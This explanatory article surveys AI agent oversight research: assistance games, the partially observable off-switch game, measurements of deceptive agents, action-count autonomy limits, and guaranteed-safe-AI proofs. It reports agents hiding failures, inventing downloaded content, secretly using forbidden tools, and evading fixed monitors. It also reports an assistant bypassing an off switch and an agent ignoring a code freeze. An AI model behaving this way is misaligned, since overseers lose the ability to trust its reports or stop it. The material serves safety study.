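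This condition fails for the storage agent if the raters never see anything that makes them believe a backup was lost. Their ratings then vary only with disk space and give no information about how bad losing a backup is. Asking the raters about a report of a lost backup would provide that information, but someone would have to think of that case first.

In practice, the trainer doesn't know all the features people use. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model of the rater can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained AI model but have not tested this.

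### When the assistant shares the human's goals

RLHF rewards an agent for ratings, which can differ from what the human wants. In an assistance game, the human and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on, so the assistant has to learn it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies the version in which both see only part of the state. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis, combines these results with results on RLHF and on switching an assistant off.

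The partially observable assistance game extends a POMDP to two players, each with its own actions and observations. It also adds a reward parameter that only the human observes. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected reward.

Giving the assistant the same reward as the human can remove its incentive to hide errors. Suppose that logging is off and an installation succeeds half the time. The human can run an experiment that gains 1 point if the installation succeeded and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, she does best not to run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she can check the log and run the experiment only if the installation succeeded, which raises the expected reward to 0.5. Because the assistant shares that reward, its optimal policy is to turn logging on, even though the log reveals its errors.

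But an optimal assistant sometimes hides information. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the state and the reward but given the human strictly more information. They prove that an assistant can have three reasons to interfere.

An assistant may interfere with what a human sees because it knows something that it has no other way to communicate. Suppose a human asks for a list of available CUDA versions but can't tell which ones work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones do, so it removes the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal hides an available version, but if she knows the assistant's rule, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. For this reason, if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy rather than its single actions, there is always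 some optimal assistant that doesn't interfere. The assistant also doesn't need to interfere if it can send messages freely, or if it knows nothing that the human doesn't.

The assistant may also need to find out what the human prefers. Suppose she has to choose between two computers, both with ordinary processors. The assistant makes one appear to be designed for graphics processors, watches which she picks, and uses what it learns when it later chooses for her. This gives her false information about the computer, and the method works only because she picks whichever option looks better. If she and the assistant could exchange messages freely, she could state her preference.

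Finally, people make more mistakes when the options look close. Suppose one of two settings for a command is better by either 1 point or 7 points, with equal probability. A full manual shows the exact difference, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. With β = 1 in the choice formula above, the human earns an average of 3.86 points with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The summary helps because the human then always expects the average difference of 4 points, so the options never look close.

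Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, in which the human and the assistant each knew different facts. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only reduced the reward. As the assistant's private information increased, it became worthwhile to hide more products, even though hiding each one also removed some of the human's information.

A monitor that raised an alarm whenever an agent withheld information would therefore also stop some helpful assistants. But a harmful agent could shorten a list in the same way, and the human could not tell the two apart from the list alone. The theorems assume that the agent and the human share goals, which a judge of a real agent has to establish. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they interfere and let users override the interference.

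### Will an assistant accept being switched off?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied an assistant that is unsure what a rational, fully informed human wants. In their off-switch game, the assistant always does best to let the human decide whether it should act. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this isn't always true when the assistant knows something the human doesn't.

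In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has code for deleting some of the human's files. Only the human knows whether her operating system is old or new, and only the assistant knows which of the two the code is meant for. The four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff for running the code in each case, and not running it earns 0.

| Human's system | Old code | New code |
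|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human doesn't know which code she is approving. She does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agree on version 2.0, where the average is 2. The overall average is then 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the overall average rises to 1.75. This is the highest possible average, so the optimal assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch.

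The assistant can always defer to the human without loss if she knows everything relevant that it knows. It never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often. In another version of the game, for example, the assistant always defers when the human can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, the optimal assistant runs one kind of code without deferring, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Giving the assistant a limited way to send messages can also make it defer less.

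If the assistant can report everything it has observed, always asking becomes optimal again. This is a reason for the storage agent to send the inspection results with each approval request, so that the human does not have to judge the command without them.

Acting without permission helps the human in these games because both players receive the same payoff. Garber and colleagues warn that a real payoff function may leave out some of her preferences, and she might then want to stop an assistant that has already acted. They also assume that the human is rational, that there is only one decision, and that asking questions doesn't reduce the payoff. Their examples prove that the earlier guarantee can fail, but don't show that it often fails.

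### Measurements on language models

Experiments on language models broadly agree with the theorems on RLHF, though few isolate the effect of what the rater could see. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured the rate of deceptive positive claims before and after RLHF. It rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative.

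Researchers have also begun to measure listeners' beliefs. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses a score called belief misalignment, which compares what a listener believes with the facts. The score correlated at 0.788 with human ratings of deception, compared with 0.609 for a count of false statements.

Agents that use tools can also misreport their work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents and found that all of them concealed failures from users. An agent that could not download a file might invent its contents, save them and report success.

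*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 tasks, each in a neutral version and a version with an inducement to deceive. The inducements were pressure, rewards, conflicting goals, and opportunities such as weak checking. They raised the average rate of deception from 10% to 51% in tasks with tools, from 10% to 37% in coding, and from 31% to 87% in long tasks. Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most honest model in long tasks, the rate rose from 1.5% to 47.8%.

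In the tasks with tools, opportunity alone made every model deceive more often. Xu and colleagues suggest that the rate was lowest in coding because running the code exposes false claims. An AI judge did the classifying and agreed with human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled cases. The study shows how finished models behave when nobody checks closely, but not whether training on incomplete ratings made them behave that way.

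Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the cause in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. They trained three small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) to answer questions by searching. The models also had access to a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. Ordinary training rewarded the models for succeeding at the task, however they did it.

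| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used forbidden tool, before training | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Used forbidden tool, after ordinary training | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Succeeded without it, before training | 15.8% | 27.6% | 33.2% |
| Succeeded without it, after ordinary training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Succeeded without it, after training with an adaptive monitor | 38.2% | 46.8% | 47.4% |

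After ordinary training, the models used the tool but presented its answers as normal search results in 5% to 15% of cases. Li and colleagues write that ordinary training drove deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks, but their own figures show that it reduced deception by the largest model from 69% to 31% in role-playing tasks where honesty meant confessing a mistake or a bad motive.

One proposed remedy gives a monitor the agent's full record and rewards the monitor for exposing deception with evidence. Another model checks the evidence, and each confirmed accusation lowers the agent's reward. In theory, honesty is the agent's best policy if the penalty outweighs the gain from deception and the checker's worst average error is less than half the reward for a correct accusation. For one of the checkers tested, the estimated error was 48.5% of that reward, just under the 50% limit.

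With this remedy, use of the forbidden tool fell to 0%, even when a 3-billion-parameter model monitored an 8-billion-parameter agent. The monitor had to keep learning along with the agent. With a fixed monitor that only gave verdicts, agents still used the tool in 37% to 100% of cases, because they found behaviour the monitor missed and training reinforced it.

The method works because the record shows which tools the agent used. It cannot detect harm that the record does not show, such as the loss of backups that the agent never discovered.

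## Can safety be judged from actions alone?

A log can record every command an agent sends, even when nobody knows what state the world was in. Osogami therefore proposes judging agents by their actions alone and limiting how many they may take in a row before a human steps in. A program can enforce this limit without observing the world, and the limit also restricts hazards that nobody has thought of. However, the limit is hard to choose. Harmless short runs are weak evidence that longer ones are safe, because the harm an action does depends on the state of the world, which the method ignores.

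### Why count actions?

Regulators have mostly judged AI models by training compute, the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Osogami accepts this as a fair guide for standard language models, but agents also gain abilities by reasoning and searching while they run. That computation is hard to count because an agent may reuse the results of an earlier search, several copies may search in parallel, and an agent that keeps learning can turn a long search into a single quick step.

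An agent affects the world only through its actions, whatever goes on inside it. Designers define its action space, the set of actions it can take, so they can leave out any action that could cause a catastrophe by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining actions are elementary steps such as writing a document, searching the web or calling a tool. Each action must be acceptable by itself in a normal state, meaning that it carries a low existential risk.

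The remaining danger comes from combinations of actions. Anyone who knew the starting state and the transition function could calculate where a sequence of actions would probably lead. Since nobody can observe the starting state, Osogami requires a sequence to be acceptable from every starting state that would normally occur without the agent.

If no sequence of up to T actions can cause a catastrophe from any normal starting state, then no agent can cause one within T actions of such a state, whatever it observes, believes or wants. This would be a powerful guarantee if someone could establish it. It would cover an agent that behaves well only during tests, and one that knowingly takes a harmful action.

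### From T − 1 actions to T

Osogami's simplest rule raises the limit on consecutive actions by one at a time. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, meaning very low-risk, an agent may take T actions in a row. If it has not finished by then, it can consult a human and continue under careful supervision. If runs of T actions go well for long enough, they also count as strongly acceptable, and the limit rises to T + 1.

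The rule assumes that a sequence of T − 1 actions leaves the world in a strongly acceptable state, and that no single action taken from such a state can lead to catastrophe. Osogami writes that these assumptions need support from empirical studies, since theory cannot guarantee them.

In the formal version, z is a sequence of actions and g(z) is an unknown measure of its danger. The sequence is acceptable if g(z) is zero or less. The distance d(z, z′) measures how much two sequences differ. Osogami assumes that similar sequences are about equally dangerous, a property called Lipschitz continuity:

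|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ d(z, z′)

A sequence is strongly acceptable if every sequence within a distance ε of it is acceptable. If a known sequence has a danger of −ε or less, any sequence within ε of it has a danger of at most −ε + ε = 0, so it is acceptable. A regulator has to choose the known sequences, how to measure distance, and the margin ε. In one of Osogami's examples, the known sequences are all sequences of up to 1,000 actions, distance is the difference in length, and ε is 1, so the agent may take 1,001 actions.

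Taken literally, this choice of distance assumes too much, because any two sequences of the same length are at distance zero. The formula would therefore make a thousand web searches exactly as dangerous as a thousand deletions. Edit distance avoids this problem by counting the actions that one must add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into the other. Every sequence of 1,001 actions is one edit away from its own first 1,000 actions, so the argument works as intended.

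Judging safety from actions alone still requires a limit on how much danger a single action can add. Osogami points out that rescaling the distance makes any Lipschitz function fit the formula. But if one action can add 10 units of danger, that action counts as a distance of 10 after rescaling, so a margin of 1 permits no further actions.

### A threshold that clean runs do not reveal

The storage company can apply Osogami's reasoning to a smaller catastrophe, the loss of all its data. Suppose it has 20 copies, and the agent can delete one at a time. The first 19 deletions lose no data, but the 20th destroys the last copy.

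By definition, runs of 19 deletions are not strongly acceptable, because one more action causes a disaster. Yet a log of those runs shows no harm, just like a log of single deletions. Harmless runs of T − 1 actions show only that T − 1 actions can be acceptable. To know that they are strongly acceptable, the regulator must already know that T actions are acceptable, which the rule was supposed to establish.

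Osogami's practical test is whether an agent shows any symptoms of unacceptable behaviour over a certain period. This works for hazards that cause small problems before large ones. He compares raising the limit to safe exploration in reinforcement learning, where a learner starts with a small set of safe choices and gradually enlarges it. Such methods typically measure how close each trial came to becoming unsafe. An engineer could do this here by counting the remaining copies, but that number is a feature of the state, and somebody would have to know that it matters.

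Restarting the count after each human check creates another gap, because an agent limited to 10 actions per run can delete all 20 copies in two runs. The person checking after the first run has to notice that half the copies are gone. Otherwise, the second run starts from a state that might never have occurred without the agent, and the evidence about normal starting states no longer applies.

### The state that the method ignores

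In the earlier storage example, production shares 5% of the company's volumes, so a shared volume is a normal starting state. If the company treats losing production data as its catastrophe, its designers have to remove the delete command from the action space.

Letting the agent inspect the volume first does not help, because a record of actions leaves out what the inspection found. One agent might delete only after a clean report and another might delete whatever the report says, but both can produce the sequence "inspect, delete". If both work only on volumes named "staging", about 0.3% of the careful agent's deletions destroy production data by the earlier figures, compared with 3.1% of the careless agent's. A belief-support shield would permit the deletion if an inspection that is never wrong came back clean, but a judge who ignores observations cannot make that exception.

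Osogami relates his approach to unobservable Markov decision processes, POMDPs in which every observation is blank. A deterministic policy for such a process is a fixed list of actions. Planning is simpler without observations, but finding the best list for a limited number of steps is still NP-hard, and some questions about unlimited runs are undecidable. This model describes what the judge sees, but the agent receives observations and can use them to choose its actions.

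Suppose a random 12-digit code protects the company's backups, and each key press counts as one action. Any fixed sequence of 12 presses has a one-in-a-trillion chance of opening the lock. If agents pressed keys at random in a million logged runs, the chance that any of them opened the lock would be one in a million. But an agent that finds the code in a file can open the lock every time. The PocketOS agent similarly found a working access token in a separate file.

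Averaging over starting states therefore hides the danger. Osogami's stricter requirement reveals it, because every sequence of 12 presses opens the lock for one possible code and is unacceptable from the starting state with that code. However, all sequences of 11 presses are safe, so a regulator could have complete evidence about them and still not know that a twelfth press can be dangerous.

Osogami acknowledges that requiring safety from every normal starting state may seem overly conservative, but argues that the starting state may matter little in practice. In an ergodic process, its influence fades over time, much as repeated shuffling makes a deck's original order irrelevant. He concedes that real environments are rarely ergodic, but defends ignoring the starting state as a practical compromise.

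Even where ergodicity holds, the starting state's influence takes time to fade, so it matters most in short sequences, which a regulator would permit first. Assuming ergodicity also means ignoring the possibility of permanent losses such as extinction. The earlier theorems on world models have the same limitation.

### Ten trillion sequences

An agent with 20 types of action can produce 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, different sequences of 10 actions. A million logged runs cover at most about one in ten million of them. Each action added to the sequence length multiplies the number of possible sequences by 20.

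Agents use some sequences of actions far more often than others, so a million runs might include most of what one agent does in its ordinary work. Those runs are useful evidence about the agent's habits, but they do not show that the untried sequences are safe. A new model or an unusual task may lead to some of those sequences.

Grouping similar actions provides more examples of each sequence. If the company sorts its 20 types of action into reading, changing and deleting, there are only 59,049 sequences of length 10, and a million runs would provide an average of about 17 examples of each. But deleting an empty volume and deleting the last backup would then count as the same action, so safe deletions of empty volumes would be treated as evidence that deleting the backup is safe.

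Developers may not have records of whole sequences of actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents one at a time, because Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into sessions. It therefore could not see how single actions combined. It could follow complete sessions only in its own coding agent, Claude Code.

### What counts as one action?

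A limit on the number of commands an agent can run does not prevent it from writing a script that deletes 1,000 files and running it with one command, or from scheduling a job that continues after the agent has stopped. A single step can also involve a lot of work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, a UK AI Security Institute test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, or an average of 37 minutes per step.

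Osogami does not settle how to count actions, but he suggests counting only those with tangible effects, such as calls to other programs and interactions with people, and leaving out the agent's internal reasoning. He writes that an agent is not yet fit for deployment if its action space is too open-ended for designers to ensure that each action is safe. By that standard, developers could not deploy a coding agent with an unrestricted command line, since a single command can erase a disk.

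Osogami claims that the number of dangerous sequences grows with length because longer sequences allow an agent to achieve more, but he does not treat length as a direct measure of risk either. His claim is true for a fixed action space, but the number of actions needed for a given result can fall as agents improve. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. For example, an agent may write a program in one go instead of in many small revisions. A fixed limit on length therefore allows a better agent to accomplish more.

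Several agents can also divide a dangerous sequence of actions between them. Osogami proposes recording their joint behaviour as an action graph, which shows how each agent's actions depend on the others'. His rule applies to the size of the graph, so a graph of N actions is acceptable if all graphs of N − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. A central controller can keep count, or the agents can report their actions to each other. This prevents an agent from escaping its limit by handing work to other agents, but it makes the evidence even harder to collect, because if two agents take five actions each, those actions can occur in 252 orders.

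Osogami has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance to cause harm. One agent might delete a backup because the original volume still exists, while another deletes the volume because a backup exists. Each action would be harmless by itself, and neither agent would know that its action was part of a sequence.

### What a developer would submit

Under the proposal, a developer or a company deploying an agent would give a regulator three things:

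- **Action space:** a description of every action the agent may take autonomously.
- **Autonomy limit:** the largest number of consecutive actions before a human must intervene, with an explanation of how the developer counts them.
- **Safety evidence:** operating records, tests and evaluations showing that shorter sequences are safe.

The regulator would review these and decide whether to allow deployment. Each type of agent would have its own limit, so an agent that controls physical equipment might get a lower limit than one that only writes text. Osogami expects developers to choose definitions that let their agents do useful work. But they would also have a commercial reason to count in a way that makes long runs look short, so the regulator would have to examine the counting method as closely as the limit.

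Osogami suggests designing the agent to track its own actions and shut down at the limit, but lists reliable halting as an open question. An external counter would be safer because an agent may not follow its instructions, as when the Replit agent made changes during a code freeze. Most agents already run inside a harness, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the software that provides the control loop and executes the tools. The harness could block action T + 1. A regulator might check for such a limit by inspecting the agent's code without running it, a method that Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose for assessing autonomy in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*. Osogami relies on legal penalties for developers who deliberately evade the limit.

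### Autonomy levels and the case against full autonomy

Other proposals classify autonomy by what the human does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and works over long periods, asking for feedback along the way. The paper also proposes that an independent body issue certificates describing how autonomously an agent behaves.

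These levels describe the human's role, which a length limit leaves vague, but they do not determine how much an agent does between consultations. An agent that consults its user after five actions could be at the same level as one that does so after 5,000. The European think tank interface proposes another five-level scale for deciding who is liable for harm. Under this scale, responsibility would shift from users to developers as autonomy increases, following the UK's approach to automated vehicles.

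Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intentional actions. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. Osogami's action space and autonomy limit reflect a similar distinction, and a regulator needs both because more autonomous actions can be less risky. When Anthropic had single actions rated on scales from 1 to 10, routine monitoring of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Claude produced these ratings, and Anthropic treats them as rough comparisons.

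Some researchers would forbid the most autonomous agents. Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy. Cohen and colleagues, whom Osogami cites, reach a similar conclusion about agents that can plan over long periods much better than people, since such agents might deceive humans or take control away from them. Osogami instead allows the limit to rise as evidence accumulates. If the evidence cannot justify an increase, the limit has to stay where it is, and in practice his position is close to a ban on long autonomous operation.

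Anthropic objects to fixed rules about how people supervise agents. It found that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells these agents, so it benefits from less friction. It notes that software is unusually easy to test and review, so its findings may not apply elsewhere.

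### How long do agents work unattended?

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January, up from less than 25 minutes in late September 2025, but became somewhat shorter after mid-January. A separate analysis, *AI Agent Autonomy*, reports a median session of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes.

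A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the sampled customer tool calls, a figure Anthropic considers an upper bound. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of a million. Claude made these classifications too, and could not always tell real actions from tests.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human workday, often with several working at once. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks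 without human help.

METR's time horizons are much longer, but they measure task length in hours of human expert work. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing. METR stresses that this is not how long the agent can work alone. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

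### What a length limit would mean today

Suppose an agent takes one action every five seconds. The table shows how often a human would have to step in before the work was finished.

| Unattended work | Actions | Pauses with a limit of 10 | Pauses with a limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds, the median Claude Code turn | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 minutes, about the longest turn in a thousand | 540 | 53 | 0 |
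| 8 hours, one agent workday | 5,760 | 575 | 5 |

A limit of 10 would not interrupt most turns, but it would make long tasks impractical. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday, each researcher would face a pause every 16 seconds. With a limit of 1,000, pauses would come about every 27 minutes, which leaves time for a real review. But that limit would almost never affect Claude Code, and it would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

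If a regulator started with a limit of 10 actions and raised it by one each week, it would take 110 years to permit an eight-hour run. Osogami intends his proposal to slow the growth of autonomy, though probably not this much. Raising the limit by 10% a week would take 67 weeks, but the last increase would add more than 500 untested actions at once. If capabilities kept doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow about twentyfold over those 67 weeks, so much of the safety record would come from far weaker agents.

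A developer could instead pause the agent only before certain actions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that normally run on their own but ask a human before irreversible operations or when sensitive data are involved. Osogami's framework also allows this, since a regulator could count only irreversible actions and set the limit very low. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a 540-action run would need about four approvals instead of 53 pauses.

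Those four approvals would be more useful than the 53 pauses if the harness can recognise irreversible actions. It cannot always do so from the command alone, because a deletion is reversible only if a backup exists elsewhere. A cautious harness would request approval before every deletion, but the person approving it would still have to find out where the backups were.

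## Can a proof about a model of the world hold in the world itself?

A proof of safety holds in the real world only if its model includes everything that could cause the harm, and the proof cannot establish that it does. Researchers who work on guaranteed safe AI accept this limit. Unlike Osogami, who leaves the state out of the judgment, they put it into an explicit model. They argue that people can inspect such a model, make it cautious and check it while an agent runs, whereas ordinary testing relies on assumptions that are often unstated.

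### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system's plan or output against both and produces evidence, such as a proof, that others can audit.

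For the storage agent, the world model would cover volumes, backups and the engineers who use them. The specification might cap each task's chance of destroying production data at one in a million. The agent could delete a volume only after the verifier had shown that the plan stays within this limit. Shields apply the same idea to small models.

An opaque neural network could write both the plan and the proof, and a verifier could check the proof without understanding the network. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a few hundred lines of code can do it, so people can trust the checker without trusting the network.

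Dalrymple and colleagues want powerful AI systems to meet numerical safety standards like those in other kinds of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The world model does not have to be exact. It can over-approximate, meaning it allows for more behaviour than will really occur. For example, it can contain a set of things an engineer might do, and the verifier then has to show that the plan is safe for all of them. Designers can also use several models, or a probability distribution over models. The proof can give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty that the plan is safe.

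Suppose the storage model allows engineers to attach the volume to production at any moment. Inspecting the volume and then deleting it fails the check, because someone could attach it between the two steps. A safer plan locks the volume against new connections and new data, copies it to a second provider, and then deletes it. The proof for this plan depends on the lock and the copy working, which the company can test. Because the plan passes whatever the engineers do, the proof doesn't depend on their intentions, which no sensor reports.

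The safer plan would still take down the live system if production was using the volume, because the specification mentions only lost data. A proof cannot correct an incomplete specification, and here too it is difficult to define harm completely.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. At the lowest level, the assumptions are hidden in the training data. Higher levels include models that human experts have audited, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The highest level uses no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. A sorting program could meet that standard, but the storage agent could not, because in some possible worlds deleting anything would be a disaster.

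### One in a million, if nothing is missing

Suppose the verifier proves that a plan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of destroying data, provided that the model is adequate. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model omits something that matters. The proof gives no protection in that case, so the most that anyone can guarantee is

overall risk ≤ (1 − m) × p + m

where p is the proved limit and m is the chance of an omission. With these numbers, the limit is 1.0001%. A better proof would hardly change it, since lowering p to one in a billion still leaves a limit of about 1%. Reducing the chance of an omission to 0.1% would lower the limit tenfold.

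The true risk may be well below 1%, because an omission does not always lead to harm. If one omission in twenty did, the risk would be about 0.05%. But the one-in-twenty figure would have to come from evidence outside the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for long tasks. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each of n steps, a plan proved safe in the model should stay safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 540 actions and an ε of 0.1%, this lower bound is 58%. Raising it to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 54,000 per step.

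Engineers can estimate such error rates for a sensor by testing it repeatedly. They have no comparable record for hazards nobody has imagined, so any value of m for the storage model is largely a judgment. Spreading probability over several models helps only if at least one of them includes the hazard.

### Objections from physics and from open worlds

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that mathematical proofs are about symbols, and nobody has a complete symbolic description of the physical world. One of their examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to search for design errors in a computer that helped it land. The verification did not cover short circuits, faulty transistors or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures,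 perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

Another objection is that the systems involved in the worst threats are too complex to simulate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that a DNA sequence has a low risk of harmful uses. But a 2022 simulation of a whole cell covered only 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple one. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a new virus might take years to show all its effects.

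Even a perfect simulation would need data about its starting point, and much of that data is missing. For example, someone who knew every rule of the hosting provider's software would still have to find out where this company's backups are. The critics add that no drone comes with a proof that it cannot crash, even though such a proof would already be very valuable.

These objections are convincing against any promise that a physical system will never cause harm, which some supporters of formal proof have come close to making. They are weaker against claims that only limit the probability of harm, and against narrower claims. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens requires no model of the human body, but the proof would not cover a pathogen missing from the list.

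Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that writing a model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write a model, but the model may still be inaccurate. They also argue that sufficiently accurate models are possible, because an AI could seriously endanger people only by carrying out complicated plans reliably. At most, this shows that such an AI could predict what its own plan depends on. It might know little about side effects, and the people checking the plan might not have its model. An agent can also do damage without a complicated plan, as the PocketOS agent did when it destroyed a database.

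Another objection is that proving safety in an open-ended environment would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty, which is impossible. A self-driving car, for example, has to estimate how reliable its perception is and predict the movements of toddlers, kangaroos and people on newly invented vehicles. Because novelty detection is limited, nobody can guarantee that the car will recognise everything new.

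A system's estimate of its own uncertainty does not have to be perfect, because a system that overestimates its uncertainty can still be safe. But the designers would need some reason to believe that the estimate was high enough. They have no such reason for hazards outside their model, unless the system treats every situation as dangerous, in which case it can do nothing useful.

### Narrower claims and running checks

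One response is to restrict the domain. A proof that a program is free of certain memory errors rules out attacks that depend on those errors, though a thief could still trick an employee into revealing a password. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann points to a project run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The project's formally verified components, among them the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

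Formal verification suits software because people wrote the rules that software follows and can give them to the verifier. The proof still applies to the running system only if the hardware follows those rules. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

Over-approximation is a second response. Like a shield, it makes the system more cautious, so it works best when a robust plan exists, such as the one with the lock and the second copy.

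Designers can also monitor the model's assumptions while the system runs. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car checks whether its assumptions about its operating conditions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, with a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Similarly, the storage company could try to restore a backup from the second provider every night and withdraw the agent's permission to delete if the restore fails.

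This works for assumptions that somebody has written down and whose failure can be detected. Like novelty detection, it would not reveal a court order to preserve a volume. Some participants in the debate therefore suggest presenting these results as proofs of safety under stated assumptions, and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce those assumptions.

### A committee of possible theories

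A proof about one model fails if that model is wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues instead consider many theories of how the world works, assuming that one is right but not which one. The average of the theories' risk estimates could be too low, because lower estimates from wrong theories can outweigh the estimate from the right one. The highest estimate is always high enough, but it may come from an absurd theory. Their method therefore takes the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible given the data.

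Suppose the storage agent is considering a deletion and has three theories:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that deletion destroys data |
|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps backups elsewhere | 90% | 0.1% |
| The provider keeps backups on the same volume | 8% | 3% |
| Production is using the volume, and no backup works | 2% | 60% |

The average risk is 1.5%, so a rule that blocks risks above 2% would permit the deletion if it used the average. The cautious method ranks the theories by probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that theory and all the more likely ones. It then uses the highest risk among the theories it kept. With an α of 5%, the second theory, whose share is 8.2%, stays, and the third, whose share is 2%, drops out. The highest remaining risk is 3%, so the rule blocks the deletion. With an α of 1%,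 the third theory also stays, and the estimate rises to 60%.

The guarantee covers data that arrive in any order and depend on the agent's own actions. If

α < δ × (the true theory's probability before any data)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set at every moment. The true risk is then never higher than the estimate. For 95% confidence, δ is 5%. If the true theory started with a probability of 1%, α would have to be below 0.05%. Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody can confirm that α is low enough. Lowering it makes the guarantee more likely to apply, but also keeps more alarming theories in the set.

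A second result, for data drawn independently from a fixed source, requires only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. With enough data, that theory's estimate of the risk is at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

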